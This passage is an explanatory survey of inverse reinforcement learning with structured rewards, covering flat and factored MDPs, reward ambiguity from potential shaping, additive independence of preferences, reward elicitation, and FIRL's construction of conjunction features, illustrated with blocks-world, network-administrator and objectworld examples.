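# Structured Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Factored, Relational and Object-Oriented Domains

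## The inverse reinforcement learning problem and flat state spaces

A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies this function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function under which an agent's observed behaviour is optimal or nearly so.

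The usual motive for inverse reinforcement learning is that good behaviour is often easier to show than to specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Although both could drive competently, they doubted that they could write down the weights. Language models present a similar problem. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process in which everything is given except the reward, which developers have to build from human data.

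Standard IRL methods represent a state as an item in a list or as a fixed-length vector of numbers. Many domains have more structure, with objects that have properties and relations to one another. A reward can use this structure if it is a sum of local terms, a logical conjunction, a first-order formula or a short program. Researchers who work on such rewards tend to claim that they transfer better to new situations and that humans can understand them. Munzer, Piot and colleagues (2015) claim both in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains*.

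### Markov decision processes and the blocks world

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value at a state is the discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts there and follows the rule:

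$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

The Q-function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ only afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest value achievable at every state, and its Q-function, $Q^*$, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{b} Q^{*}(s',b)$$

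In the Bellman optimality equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Solving an MDP means finding $Q^*$, or a policy that always picks an action with the highest $Q^*$. Given $Q^*$ and the transition probabilities, we can subtract the second term to recover $R$, so each optimal Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function.

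The blocks world illustrates this. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, call it by far the most frequent example in the AI planning literature since the 1960s, but concede that it has little direct practical significance. In Munzer and colleagues' version, the objects are blocks and a floor. The predicates, which are properties of objects or relations between them, include on(X, Y), which is true if X sits on Y; clear(X), which is true if X is a block with nothing on top of it; cube(X) and floor(X), which give X's type; and the colour predicates red and blue. An agent can wait, which changes nothing, or move one block at a time, provided nothing is on top of that block or the block it will land on.

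This domain has two tasks. The stack reward is 1 when all the blocks stand in a single tower and 0 otherwise. The unstack reward is 1 when every block is on the floor and 0 otherwise.

These very short descriptions cover a large number of states. A state is a way of dividing the named blocks into ordered towers. Three blocks allow 13 states: six with a single tower, six with a tower of two beside a lone block, and one with every block on the floor. In his course *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, Helmert (2025) gives 501 states for five blocks, 4,051 for six, and 65,573,803,186,921 (about 6.6 × 10<sup>13</sup>) for fifteen.

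### Learning a reward and copying a policy

An IRL problem consists of a set of demonstrations and an MDP without a reward function. Each demonstration is a sequence of states and actions from an agent called the expert, which need not be especially skilled. The task is to find a reward function that best explains the demonstrations.

One could skip the reward altogether and copy the expert. The simplest way of doing so, behaviour cloning, is plain supervised learning, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels:

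$$\pi_{\text{BC}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}} \big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrated state-action pairs. Cloning needs no model of the environment and solves no MDP, so it is much the cheaper option. (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, file both approaches under "imitation learning". Munzer and colleagues keep that name for copying.)

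The argument for the extra effort of learning a reward is that the reward can remain useful when the environment changes. Suppose an expert always builds its tower on whichever pile is already tallest, and someone then glues one of the other blocks to the floor. A clone keeps trying to lift the glued block, because that is what the expert did in such states. An agent with the stack reward can replan and build on top of the glued block. In a similar test by Munzer and colleagues, the agent with a learned reward recovered, while the copied policy did not. More generally, Arora and Doshi (2018) argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even slight changes in the transition probabilities can make a policy useless while leaving the reward as good as before. They add that if the new environment has extra states, a learned reward probably just needs extending. How easy it is to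 extend depends a great deal on how the reward is written.

### Three ways of fitting a reward

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a vector of $k$ numbers describing the state. The value of a policy then depends only on how much of each feature the policy can expect to meet, a vector that they call its feature expectations:

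$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right], \qquad \text{value of } \pi = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

If a learner's feature expectations lie within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, its value lies within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for any weight vector of length at most 1. The learner can therefore try to match $\mu$ without knowing $w$. The algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, solves the MDP for those weights, and adds the resulting policy to the list. It stops when the margin falls to $\epsilon$. The bound that Abbeel and Ng prove on the number of rounds grows with the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of states, but each round requires solving a complete MDP. They also note that the procedure guarantees performance close to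 the expert's but may not recover the expert's reward.

Many policies, and many mixtures of policies, can match the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, break the tie by choosing the distribution over behaviour that matches the expert and is otherwise as uncommitted as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives each path $\zeta$ through the state space the probability

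$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $f_\zeta$ is the sum of the features along the path, $\theta$ the reward weights and $Z(\theta)$ a normalising constant. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. Fitting means climbing the likelihood of the demonstrations, and the gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the model's. The model's counts depend on how often it visits each state, so every gradient step needs a backward pass over the state space, much like solving the MDP, and then a forward pass. For environments with chance in them, Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a variant that counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, since the plain version develops a taste for actions with uncertain outcomes.

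Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do not look for a single reward. They start from a prior distribution over rewards and update it on the expert's choices, with a softmax likelihood:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^{*}(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\alpha Q^{*}(s,b;R)}}$$

The number $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the expert. When $\alpha$ is zero, the expert picks actions at random, and as $\alpha$ grows, it almost always picks the best one. Because the likelihood contains $Q^*$, evaluating each candidate reward requires solving an MDP, and a sampler goes through many candidates. Their PolicyWalk algorithm reduces this computation by moving in small steps and repairing the previous optimal policy when it stops being optimal, which usually takes only a few updates. *Walking The Values In Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and Gatsis,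 2024) still describes the amount of computation as a key challenge for the Bayesian approach.

The last two formulas look alike but can give the same routes different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first turn. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The softmax over actions gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each, because they split the probability of their shared turn. On GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, in a road network with over 300,000 states, the path model's top prediction covered 78.8% of the distance of held-out routes, against 77.3% for the action model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The path model's lead over the action model is small but statistically significant. These data come from people, whereas the experts in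 Abbeel and Ng's gridworld and Ramachandran and Amir's random MDPs were simulated.

In their original form, all three methods therefore solve an MDP, or something close to one, inside their main loop. A few later algorithms avoid this by turning IRL into a supervised learning problem, and one of them became the basis for relational IRL.

### Why the behaviour does not settle the reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. This set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy, including the expert's, has zero return under it and is therefore optimal.

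The softmax likelihood does get rid of this case in practice: under a zero reward it predicts random choices, which fits a purposeful expert badly. Potential shaping is harder to shake off. Pick any bounded function $\Phi$ of the state, the potential, and add to the reward of every transition the term

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along any path, the discounted sum of these terms telescopes. Each $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels against the $-\Phi$ of the next step, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. $Q^*(s,a)$ therefore becomes $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ for every action, so the ranking of actions in each state does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the MDP, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies is multiplying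 the reward by a positive number.

A shaped reward can look very different from the original. In the five-block stack task, let $\Phi$ be the number of blocks that rest on another block, and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. The original reward is 0 for every move and 1 for each step spent waiting beside the finished tower. Starting with no blocks stacked, the shaped reward is 0.9 for putting the first block on another, then 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for the next three, and 0.6 per step for waiting at the end. Someone who saw only the shaped reward would probably conclude that the expert values lifting blocks for its own sake, yet both rewards have the same optimal policies. They also have the same softmax likelihood, because $\Phi(s)$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator and cancels, so only the prior can distinguish them.

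Gleave and Toyer point out that differences of scale and shaping never change the optimal policy and can be ignored for many purposes. Other differences do change it, perhaps only in states that the expert never visited, and these cause problems when somebody reuses the reward elsewhere. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) work out how far the ambiguity goes in general.

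### Flat state spaces and the sixth block

A flat state space treats each state as a separate item, with no internal parts that a method can use. Ramachandran and Amir, for example, number the states from 1 to $N$ and represent the reward as a list of $N$ numbers. For five blocks, the list has 501 entries. The stack reward has the value 1 for 120 states, one for each order of the tower, and 0 for the other 381. The unstack reward has the value 1 for only one state.

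Such a table can represent any reward function on those 501 states, even one that rewards only a particular tower. It also remains usable when the dynamics change. If someone glues a block down, the states stay the same, so a planner can use the old table with the new transition probabilities.

Adding a sixth block, f, gives 4,051 states, none of which is on the old list. Ignoring f and looking up the arrangement of the other five blocks gives wrong rewards. If those five form a tower and f is on the floor beside it, the table returns 1 for the stack task even though one move remains. For the unstack task, it can return 1 when f is on top of another block. The table does not record what the 120 rewarded states have in common, so it provides no basis for assigning rewards to the new states, and Arora and Doshi's remark about new states does not apply here.

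Ignoring the structure that states share is a drawback even when the number of blocks stays at five. Evidence that the expert likes the tower a-b-c-d-e affects the reward inferred for e-d-c-b-a only indirectly, through the moves that connect them. Ramachandran and Amir addressed this problem in a set of adventure games, whose states recorded facts such as whether the player had a key. They replaced the independent prior with one that links the rewards of states differing in a single fact.

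Size is also a problem. At eight bytes an entry, a reward table for fifteen blocks would fill over 500 terabytes, and the methods above would have to sweep through the state space repeatedly. The task itself doesn't require this, though. Helmert notes that simple algorithms can get from any arrangement of $n$ blocks to any other in time proportional to $n$, if the route need not be the shortest. They can do this because they work with blocks and towers rather than a list of every state.

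The standard way to avoid learning a separate reward for each state is to use a fixed list of features. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, 64 features, one per region, replace the 16,384 cells of a grid. The blocks world could have one feature for each possible fact of the form on(a, b) or on(a, floor), which gives 25 weights for five blocks. This fixes the size problem, but a sixth block adds 11 features, and demonstrations with five blocks provide no information about their weights. A weighted sum of these features also cannot equal 1 on every complete tower and 0 everywhere else, which is one reason to join facts with "and". A feature like "exactly one block is clear" still works with six blocks because it names no particular block, and rewards with variables in place of names carry over for the same reason. But a designer who supplies that feature has already written the stack reward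 by hand.

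## Rewards that are sums of local terms

Some rewards are sums of many small terms, each depending on only a few facts about the state. Such a reward requires states that have parts, and it falls between a table with one entry per state and a single hand-written feature.

### Factored MDPs

*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of a system administrator who looks after a network of computers. Suppose 20 machines are connected in a ring, each either working or failed. At every step she can reboot one machine or do nothing, and she earns money for each machine that works.

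This is a factored MDP: its states are assignments of values to variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$ (here, one two-valued variable per machine), and its transitions and rewards depend on few variables at a time. A dynamic Bayesian network describes the transitions. It is a diagram with one node for each variable now and one for each variable at the next step, and arrows run into each next-step variable from the current variables that directly influence it, which are its parents. The probability of the whole next state is a product of local probabilities:

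$$P(x' \mid x, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i\big(x'_i \mid x[\text{parents of } X'_i], a\big)$$

where $x[C]$ means the values that state $x$ gives to the variables in $C$. In a one-way ring, the parents of a machine's next state are its own current state and that of the machine before it. If nobody reboots it, a working machine keeps working with probability 0.95 when its neighbour works and 0.475 when its neighbour has failed. A failed machine recovers with probability 0.0475 or 0.0238 respectively, and a reboot always succeeds. For the "do nothing" action, four numbers per machine make 80 in all. An explicit table of transitions between all pairs of states would need about 1.1 trillion.

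The reward has a similar form, with a sum in place of the product:

$$R(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{r} R_j\big(x[C_j]\big)$$

Each $C_j$ is a small set of variables. The administrator's pay needs only single-variable terms, but a pairwise term could add a bonus when two adjacent machines both work. A term over $k$ binary variables has $2^k$ entries, so twenty pairwise terms have 80 entries in total, compared with $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 for a full reward table over 20 binary variables. The saving disappears if the terms get large.

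The 80 entries are not all independent. Any amount that depends on machine 3 alone can move from the term for machines 2 and 3 to the term for machines 3 and 4 without changing the total. In the ring, 41 numbers are enough to specify the total: a constant, one effect per machine and one interaction per adjacent pair. The individual tables therefore have no fixed meaning without a convention for dividing up the total.

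### What carries over from flat IRL

A sum of local terms is a weighted sum of features. Each table entry is the weight of its own yes-or-no feature, such as "machine 2 works and machine 3 has failed". Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method therefore apply unchanged. Linear rewards over given features are still used, for example in *Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?* (2026).

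With these features, the expert's feature expectations are just the discounted frequencies of each local configuration, which are easy to estimate by counting. Abbeel and Ng prove how many demonstrations $m$ are enough. If the features lie between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, the learner comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert's value, with probability at least $1-\delta$, when

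$$m \;\geq\; \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

where $k$ is the number of features. The number of states doesn't appear. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 1$ (a tenth of the largest possible value), 80 features call for about 129,000 demonstrations. A flat table, treated as one feature per state, calls for 3.7 billion. These are worst-case guarantees, so the comparison matters more than the absolute figures.

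The comparison needs care, however, because Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, prove a bound in which $k$ appears only inside the logarithm. They believe their analysis also covers Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. With the same settings and exact planning, their bound gives about 14,500 demonstrations for 80 features and 31,600 for a million, so factoring the reward appears at first to help little.

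The advantage of local terms now comes from the assumption about the weights. Suppose the reward is the fraction of machines that work. Its weights add up to 2 when it is written as 80 local entries, but to 524,288 when it is written as one entry per state. To satisfy the assumption, we must divide both the reward and $\epsilon$ by that sum, and both bounds grow with $1/\epsilon^2$. The flat table therefore still needs far more data for this reward, though it would not for a reward that picks out a single state.

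The bounds also assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) points out that when the learner has to estimate them from samples, the sample complexity again depends on the number of states, unless one makes further assumptions about the dynamics. A factored transition model is one such assumption, since it replaces the trillion-entry table with 80 numbers. Without such structure, the dependence can be steep. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a bound that grows with the square of the number of states for a learner that chooses which states to ask the expert about, although the paper does not claim that the bound is tight.

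### Why planning stays hard

Reducing the number of reward parameters does not shrink the MDP inside the IRL loop. Arora and Doshi observe that its number of states grows exponentially with the number of state components. A factored reward also does not, in general, lead to a factored value function.

Suppose the administrator is paid only for machine 1, so the reward depends on one variable. If she does nothing, the expected reward one step ahead depends on machine 1 and on machine 20, its neighbour in the ring. Two steps ahead it also depends on machine 19, and nineteen steps ahead it depends on all 20 machines. These effects are not additive. By the probabilities above, a failure of machine 20 lowers the chance that machine 1 works at the next step by 0.475 if machine 1 works now, but by only 0.024 if it has already failed. The value function therefore contains an interaction that the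 reward lacks. Koller and Parr (2013), in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*, state the general result that the value function eventually depends, in an unstructured way, on every variable that directly or indirectly influences a reward.

Their response was to approximate. They assume that the value function, though not a sum of local terms, is often close to one:

$$V(x) \approx \sum_{j} w_j\, h_j\big(x[C_j]\big)$$

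where the designer chooses the basis functions $h_j$, such as "machine 3 works", and the planner has to find the weights. Guestrin and colleagues do this with a linear program. It minimises a weighted sum of the approximate values, subject to the constraint that in every state $x$ and for every action $a$,

$$\sum_j w_j h_j(x) \;\geq\; R(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a) \sum_j w_j h_j(x')$$

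This program has one unknown per basis function, but for 20 machines it has 21 × 1,048,576 constraints, about 22 million.

The expected next value of $h_j$ depends only on the parents of the variables in $C_j$, so the difference between the two sides of a constraint is a sum of functions of a few variables each. The constraints for one action all hold if the largest violation over all states is zero or less. To find this maximum, we start with machine 1, compute the largest contribution it can make for each setting of its two neighbours, and store the four results as a new local term. We then do the same for machine 2, and so on round the ring. Guestrin and colleagues write these intermediate maxima into the linear program as extra variables. With one basis function per machine, a few thousand constraints then replace the 22 million, and the solution is the same. They report experiments on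 problems with over 10<sup>40</sup> states, about as many as 133 machines would have.

The reduction to a smaller program introduces no error, but approximating the value function can. There is no general guarantee on the quality of the resulting policy, and poorly chosen basis functions can produce a poor one. The result also depends on which states the approximation fits best. Koller and Parr give an example with four states in a row, a reward in the middle two, and values approximated by a parabola. When the fit gives most weight to states that the current policy visits often, policy iteration alternates forever between "always go right" and "always go left", neither of which is optimal. Weighting all states equally leads to the optimal policy.

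In principle, an IRL method can use such a planner. Syed and Schapire's performance guarantee accounts for both the planner's error and the error in estimating the learner's feature expectations. The estimation error is easy to keep small in a factored MDP, because simulating one step takes only one random draw per machine. But nobody knows in advance how large the planning error will be, and an IRL algorithm calls the planner repeatedly with different rewards.

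### Methods that avoid repeated planning

One alternative is to solve for the reward and the value function in a single optimisation problem. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, formulates IRL as one convex quadratic program over reward weights and state values. Its constraints require the expert's action to beat the others in every state by a margin, with penalties where it fails to. This removes the outer loop, but the program still has a value variable for every state and a penalty variable for every alternative action in each state. For 20 machines, that is a million value variables and 21 million penalty variables.

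Replacing the million values with a sum of basis functions would be a natural next step. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) do something close to this for continuous states and actions in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*. They restrict the unknown functions to linear combinations of given ones, sample a finite number of constraints, and prove probabilistic guarantees for the result. Their method doesn't use factored structure. Guestrin and colleagues' method, which handles all the constraints without sampling, looks like a good match, but it would also need a compact description of the expert's policy.

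*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses ordinary supervised learning to avoid listing the states. It first trains a classifier to predict the expert's actions. In the maximum-entropy model, the logarithm of an action's probability equals its Q-value minus an amount that is the same for every action in that state, so differences between the classifier's log-probabilities give the differences between Q-values. A normalisation, such as fixing the reward of one action in every state, removes the remaining ambiguity. Regression on the Bellman equation then gives the Q-function, and from it the reward. However, the regression has to fit a Q-function, which, for the reasons above, may need interaction terms even when the reward is additive.

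Adversarial methods train a reward to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, using only samples of each. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents them as the alternative to solving Bellman equations. One of these methods splits the learned score into a reward and a potential-shaping term, and keeps only the reward for use elsewhere. The split is guaranteed to work when transitions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. Machines in the computer network fail at random, so the split would only be approximate.

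### Additivity as a claim about preferences

Writing a reward as a sum saves memory, but it also restricts which preferences the reward can represent. Boutilier (2014), in *CSC 2534 Lecture Slides*, gives the example of a car buyer who scores colour, doors and engine power separately, each from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A red two-door car with 280 horsepower gets 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. This formula cannot represent the preferences of a buyer who likes red only on powerful cars.

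An additive utility function exists exactly when the attributes are additively independent, a condition Boutilier takes from Keeney and Raiffa's work on decisions with multiple objectives. Attributes are additively independent if a person is indifferent between any two lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that give each attribute, considered on its own, the same probabilities. Such a person cares how likely each attribute is, but not whether attributes occur together.

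Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, give a small example in which it fails. A person values the four combinations of health and wealth as follows, and can choose between two lotteries:

| Outcome | Value | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy and wealthy | 5 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Healthy only | 2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Wealthy only | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
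| Expected value | | 2 | 2.5 |

Both lotteries give a one-half chance of health and a one-half chance of wealth, yet the person prefers B. No sum of a health term and a wealth term can reproduce these values. In any such sum, each term's high and low values appear once in the first and last outcomes and once in the middle two, so the two pairs must have equal totals, but here the totals are 5 and 3.

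The failure is easy to miss because this person prefers being healthy whether or not they are wealthy, and their attitude to gambles on health doesn't depend on their wealth. Bacchus and Grove call this utility independence and describe such judgements as fairly natural and common. But utility independence is weaker than additive independence and does not justify writing utility as a sum.

Suppose we use IRL to fit an additive reward to this person's choices. Every additive reward gives A and B the same expected value, so a softmax model gives each option a probability of one half, however often the person picks B. If B also carries a fee that lowers its value by 0.2 and the person still picks it, the additive reward can fit that choice only by treating the fee as desirable. The closest additive approximation assigns 4.5, 2.5, 1.5 and −0.5 to the four outcomes, an error of 0.5 on each. Abbeel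 and Ng show that when the true reward lies outside the span of the features, the learner's loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest such error. This bound does not rule out a misleading weight on the fee.

A non-additive reward can have the same optimal policies as an additive one. The unstack reward in the blocks world fails the same test, because putting a on b lowers the reward from 1 to 0 when every block is on the floor but changes nothing when c is already on d. A reward that counts the blocks on the floor is a sum of one-block terms, and it has the same optimal policies because both rewards favour putting one more block on the floor at every step until all of them are there. Demonstrations of unstacking therefore provide no evidence against additivity, whereas the health and wealth choices do because they require trade-offs between combinations of health and wealth.

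The usual fix is to let the terms share variables. The utility of health and wealth can then be written as 2 × healthy + 1 × wealthy + 2 × (healthy and wealthy), where the last term is the conjunction of the two features. Bacchus and Grove define generalized additive independence for sets of variables $Z_1, \dots, Z_k$ that may overlap. This condition requires a person to be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same joint probabilities to the variables within each set. They prove that it holds exactly when the utility is a sum of one function per set. A single set containing every variable always satisfies the definition, so the condition is informative only if the sets are small.

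A linear IRL algorithm that matches only feature expectations assumes that generalized additive independence holds for the expert. For an additive reward, the feature expectations are the discounted probabilities of the configurations within each set of variables. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever the local tables contain.

Bacchus and Grove doubt that anyone could reasonably find the right sets by looking for generalized additive independence directly, and suggest asking simpler questions about pairs of variables. The designer draws a graph with the variables as nodes, and leaves out the edge between two variables if, once all the others are fixed, the person does not care which values of the two occur together. The reward is then a sum of one term for each maximal clique, a group of nodes that are all connected to one another and to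 which no other node can be added. For a ring of 20 machines, the maximal cliques are the 20 adjacent pairs, which gives the 80-entry reward from before. The graph can miss some structure. If three variables interact in pairs but have no three-way interaction, the graph is a triangle, which allows a full table over all three even though tables over the pairs would be enough.

### Eliciting additive rewards

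Research on preference elicitation has used additivity more directly than IRL research has. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) describes a system for users who have difficulty stating precise rewards. The system asks questions such as whether a particular reward is at least some amount, and keeps the set of rewards that fit the answers so far. Meanwhile, it recommends a policy by minimax regret. A policy's regret is the most value a user could lose by following it instead of the best policy, under any reward still in the set, and the system picks the policy with the least regret. It can stop asking when this regret is low enough, often long before the answers determine the reward exactly.

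A flat MDP may have a separate reward to ask about for every state. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, extend the approach to factored MDPs whose rewards are additively independent. Questions can then be about local values and the weights that put them on a common scale, as in the car example, instead of whole states. They develop elicitation heuristics based on decision theory, along with exact and approximate algorithms for finding robust policies when the additive reward is only partly known. They evaluate these in autonomic computing (systems that manage their own computing resources) and assistive technology. They assume additive independence, so the evaluations do not test whether people's preferences satisfy it.

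Planning remains a problem here too. One way to compute regret faster is to work with the nondominated policies, those not ruled out by what is known about the reward. In a companion paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier report that there are generally too many of these policies for this to save time, and they propose adding and pruning policies as the answers come in.

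Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, let the terms of a utility over single decisions overlap, and use the local structure to keep the computation feasible in tasks such as searching a product database. An elicitation system can also ask the user to choose between lotteries A and B and add a joint term if the answer requires one, whereas an IRL method needs a demonstration that happens to involve such a choice.

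### Factored structure in recent IRL research

Very little IRL work from 2025 and 2026 appears to exploit factored structure, though there may be exceptions in multi-agent and bandit IRL. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) represents the reward as a vector with one entry per state, much as Ramachandran and Amir did in 2007. Research on factored MDPs continues, but with the reward given. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) still uses the system administrator as an example. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) is about learning the state variables, which many methods that exploit factored structure need in advance. It does this for ordinary reinforcement learning, but an IRL method that starts from images would need them too.

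The closest recent work concerns structure over time. A standard MDP adds up rewards across time steps, so it can't reward visiting a charging station and then a delivery point unless the state records the first visit. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer a reward machine, a small automaton that changes its internal state as basic facts about the world become true and gives rewards accordingly. They prove that their algorithm, which uses a logic solver, recovers the true machine up to an equivalence class if it is given the expert's policy after every attainable sequence of facts up to a sufficient length. That length depends on the number of states in the MDP, so the method is still subject to the growth that factoring is meant to avoid.

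## Building reward features from logical conjunctions

In the health and wealth example, a weighted sum worked once it had a term for having both, and it was obvious which two facts to join. With dozens of facts, a designer usually can't tell which ones interact. The methods in this section need the designer to supply only atomic features, which are basic yes-or-no properties of a state. They search for composite features, which join atomic features or their negations with "and", and learn a weight for each.

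### What conjunctions add, and how many there are

A common test problem for these methods is objectworld, a square grid with coloured objects in random places. An agent can step in four directions or stay put, and each action has a 30% chance of moving it in a random direction instead. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use atomic features of the form "the nearest object of colour $i$ is less than $j$ cells away". Let $p$ be true less than 3 cells from an object of colour 1, and $q$ less than 2 cells from an object of colour 2. The true reward is 1 where both hold, −2 where $p$ holds without $q$, and 0 everywhere else.

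No weighted sum of atomic features equals this reward. Far from colour 1, $q$ makes no difference, so its weight has to be zero. Close to colour 1, $q$ has to raise the reward by 3. The best compromise is still wrong by 0.75 in some cells. With conjunctions, the reward is linear again:

$$R(s) = 1\cdot(p \wedge q) \;-\; 2\cdot(p \wedge \neg q)$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The sum −2·$p$ + 3·($p \wedge q$) gives the same rewards, so a learner can recover the function exactly and still write it differently.

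Conjunctions can represent any reward that depends only on the atoms, since each combination of atom values can have its own conjunction. Using one for every combination would recreate the reward table, so the approach helps only when a few short conjunctions are enough. With negation, conjunctions can also express "or". For example, a driver might slow down if a police car or a police motorcycle is near. This condition is false exactly when "no police car near and no police motorcycle near" is true, so a constant minus that conjunction represents it.

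Each atom can appear in a conjunction as it is, appear negated, or be absent, so $M$ atoms give up to $3^M$ conjunctions. Choi and Kim's highway task, in which a car moves through slower traffic on a three-lane road, has 31 atoms. Four give the car's speed, three its lane, and 24 the distance to the nearest vehicle of each of four kinds (police or civilian, car or motorcycle). That makes about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> conjunctions. Many are contradictory, such as "speed 1 and speed 2", and others are duplicates, but about 65 million cover different sets of situations. The demonstrations last only 200 time steps, which is far too little data to fit 65 million weights without a strong preference for short lists of features.

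### FIRL: fitting a tree to a provisional reward

In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) use a regression tree to build short lists of reward features. Their algorithm, FIRL, takes an MDP without a reward, example paths from an expert, and a large collection of atomic features, which they call component features. It then alternates between an optimization step and a fitting step.

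The optimization step keeps the current composite features $\Phi$ fixed. It looks for a reward that explains the demonstrations and is as close as possible to one that those features can express:

$$\min_R \; \lVert R - \text{Proj}_\Phi(R) \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that every demonstrated action is optimal under } R$$

Here $\text{Proj}_\Phi(R)$ is the weighted sum of current features closest to $R$. The optimization problem is a quadratic program, which has a squared objective and linear constraints. Because $R$ has a separate value for each state, it can depart from the current features wherever the demonstrations require it, and these departures indicate where the features are inadequate.

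The fitting step turns $R$ back into a list of features by growing a regression tree. Each node tests one atom and sends states down a "yes" branch or a "no" branch. The algorithm chooses tests that make the rewards within each branch as similar as possible. Each leaf becomes a composite feature, the conjunction of the answers on the path to it. This splits features that cover states with different rewards and merges features whose rewards are alike. A fully grown tree would reproduce every small fluctuation in $R$. According to Budhraja and Oates (2016), in *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, FIRL therefore selects a sub-tree that fits without significant loss. The leaves of this sub-tree are the features for the next optimization step.

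An ideal run on objectworld would split first on $p$ and then, where $p$ holds, on $q$, giving the leaves $\neg p$, $p \wedge q$ and $p \wedge \neg q$. A reward that is constant on each leaf can explain the expert's behavior, so the distance in the optimization step falls to zero.

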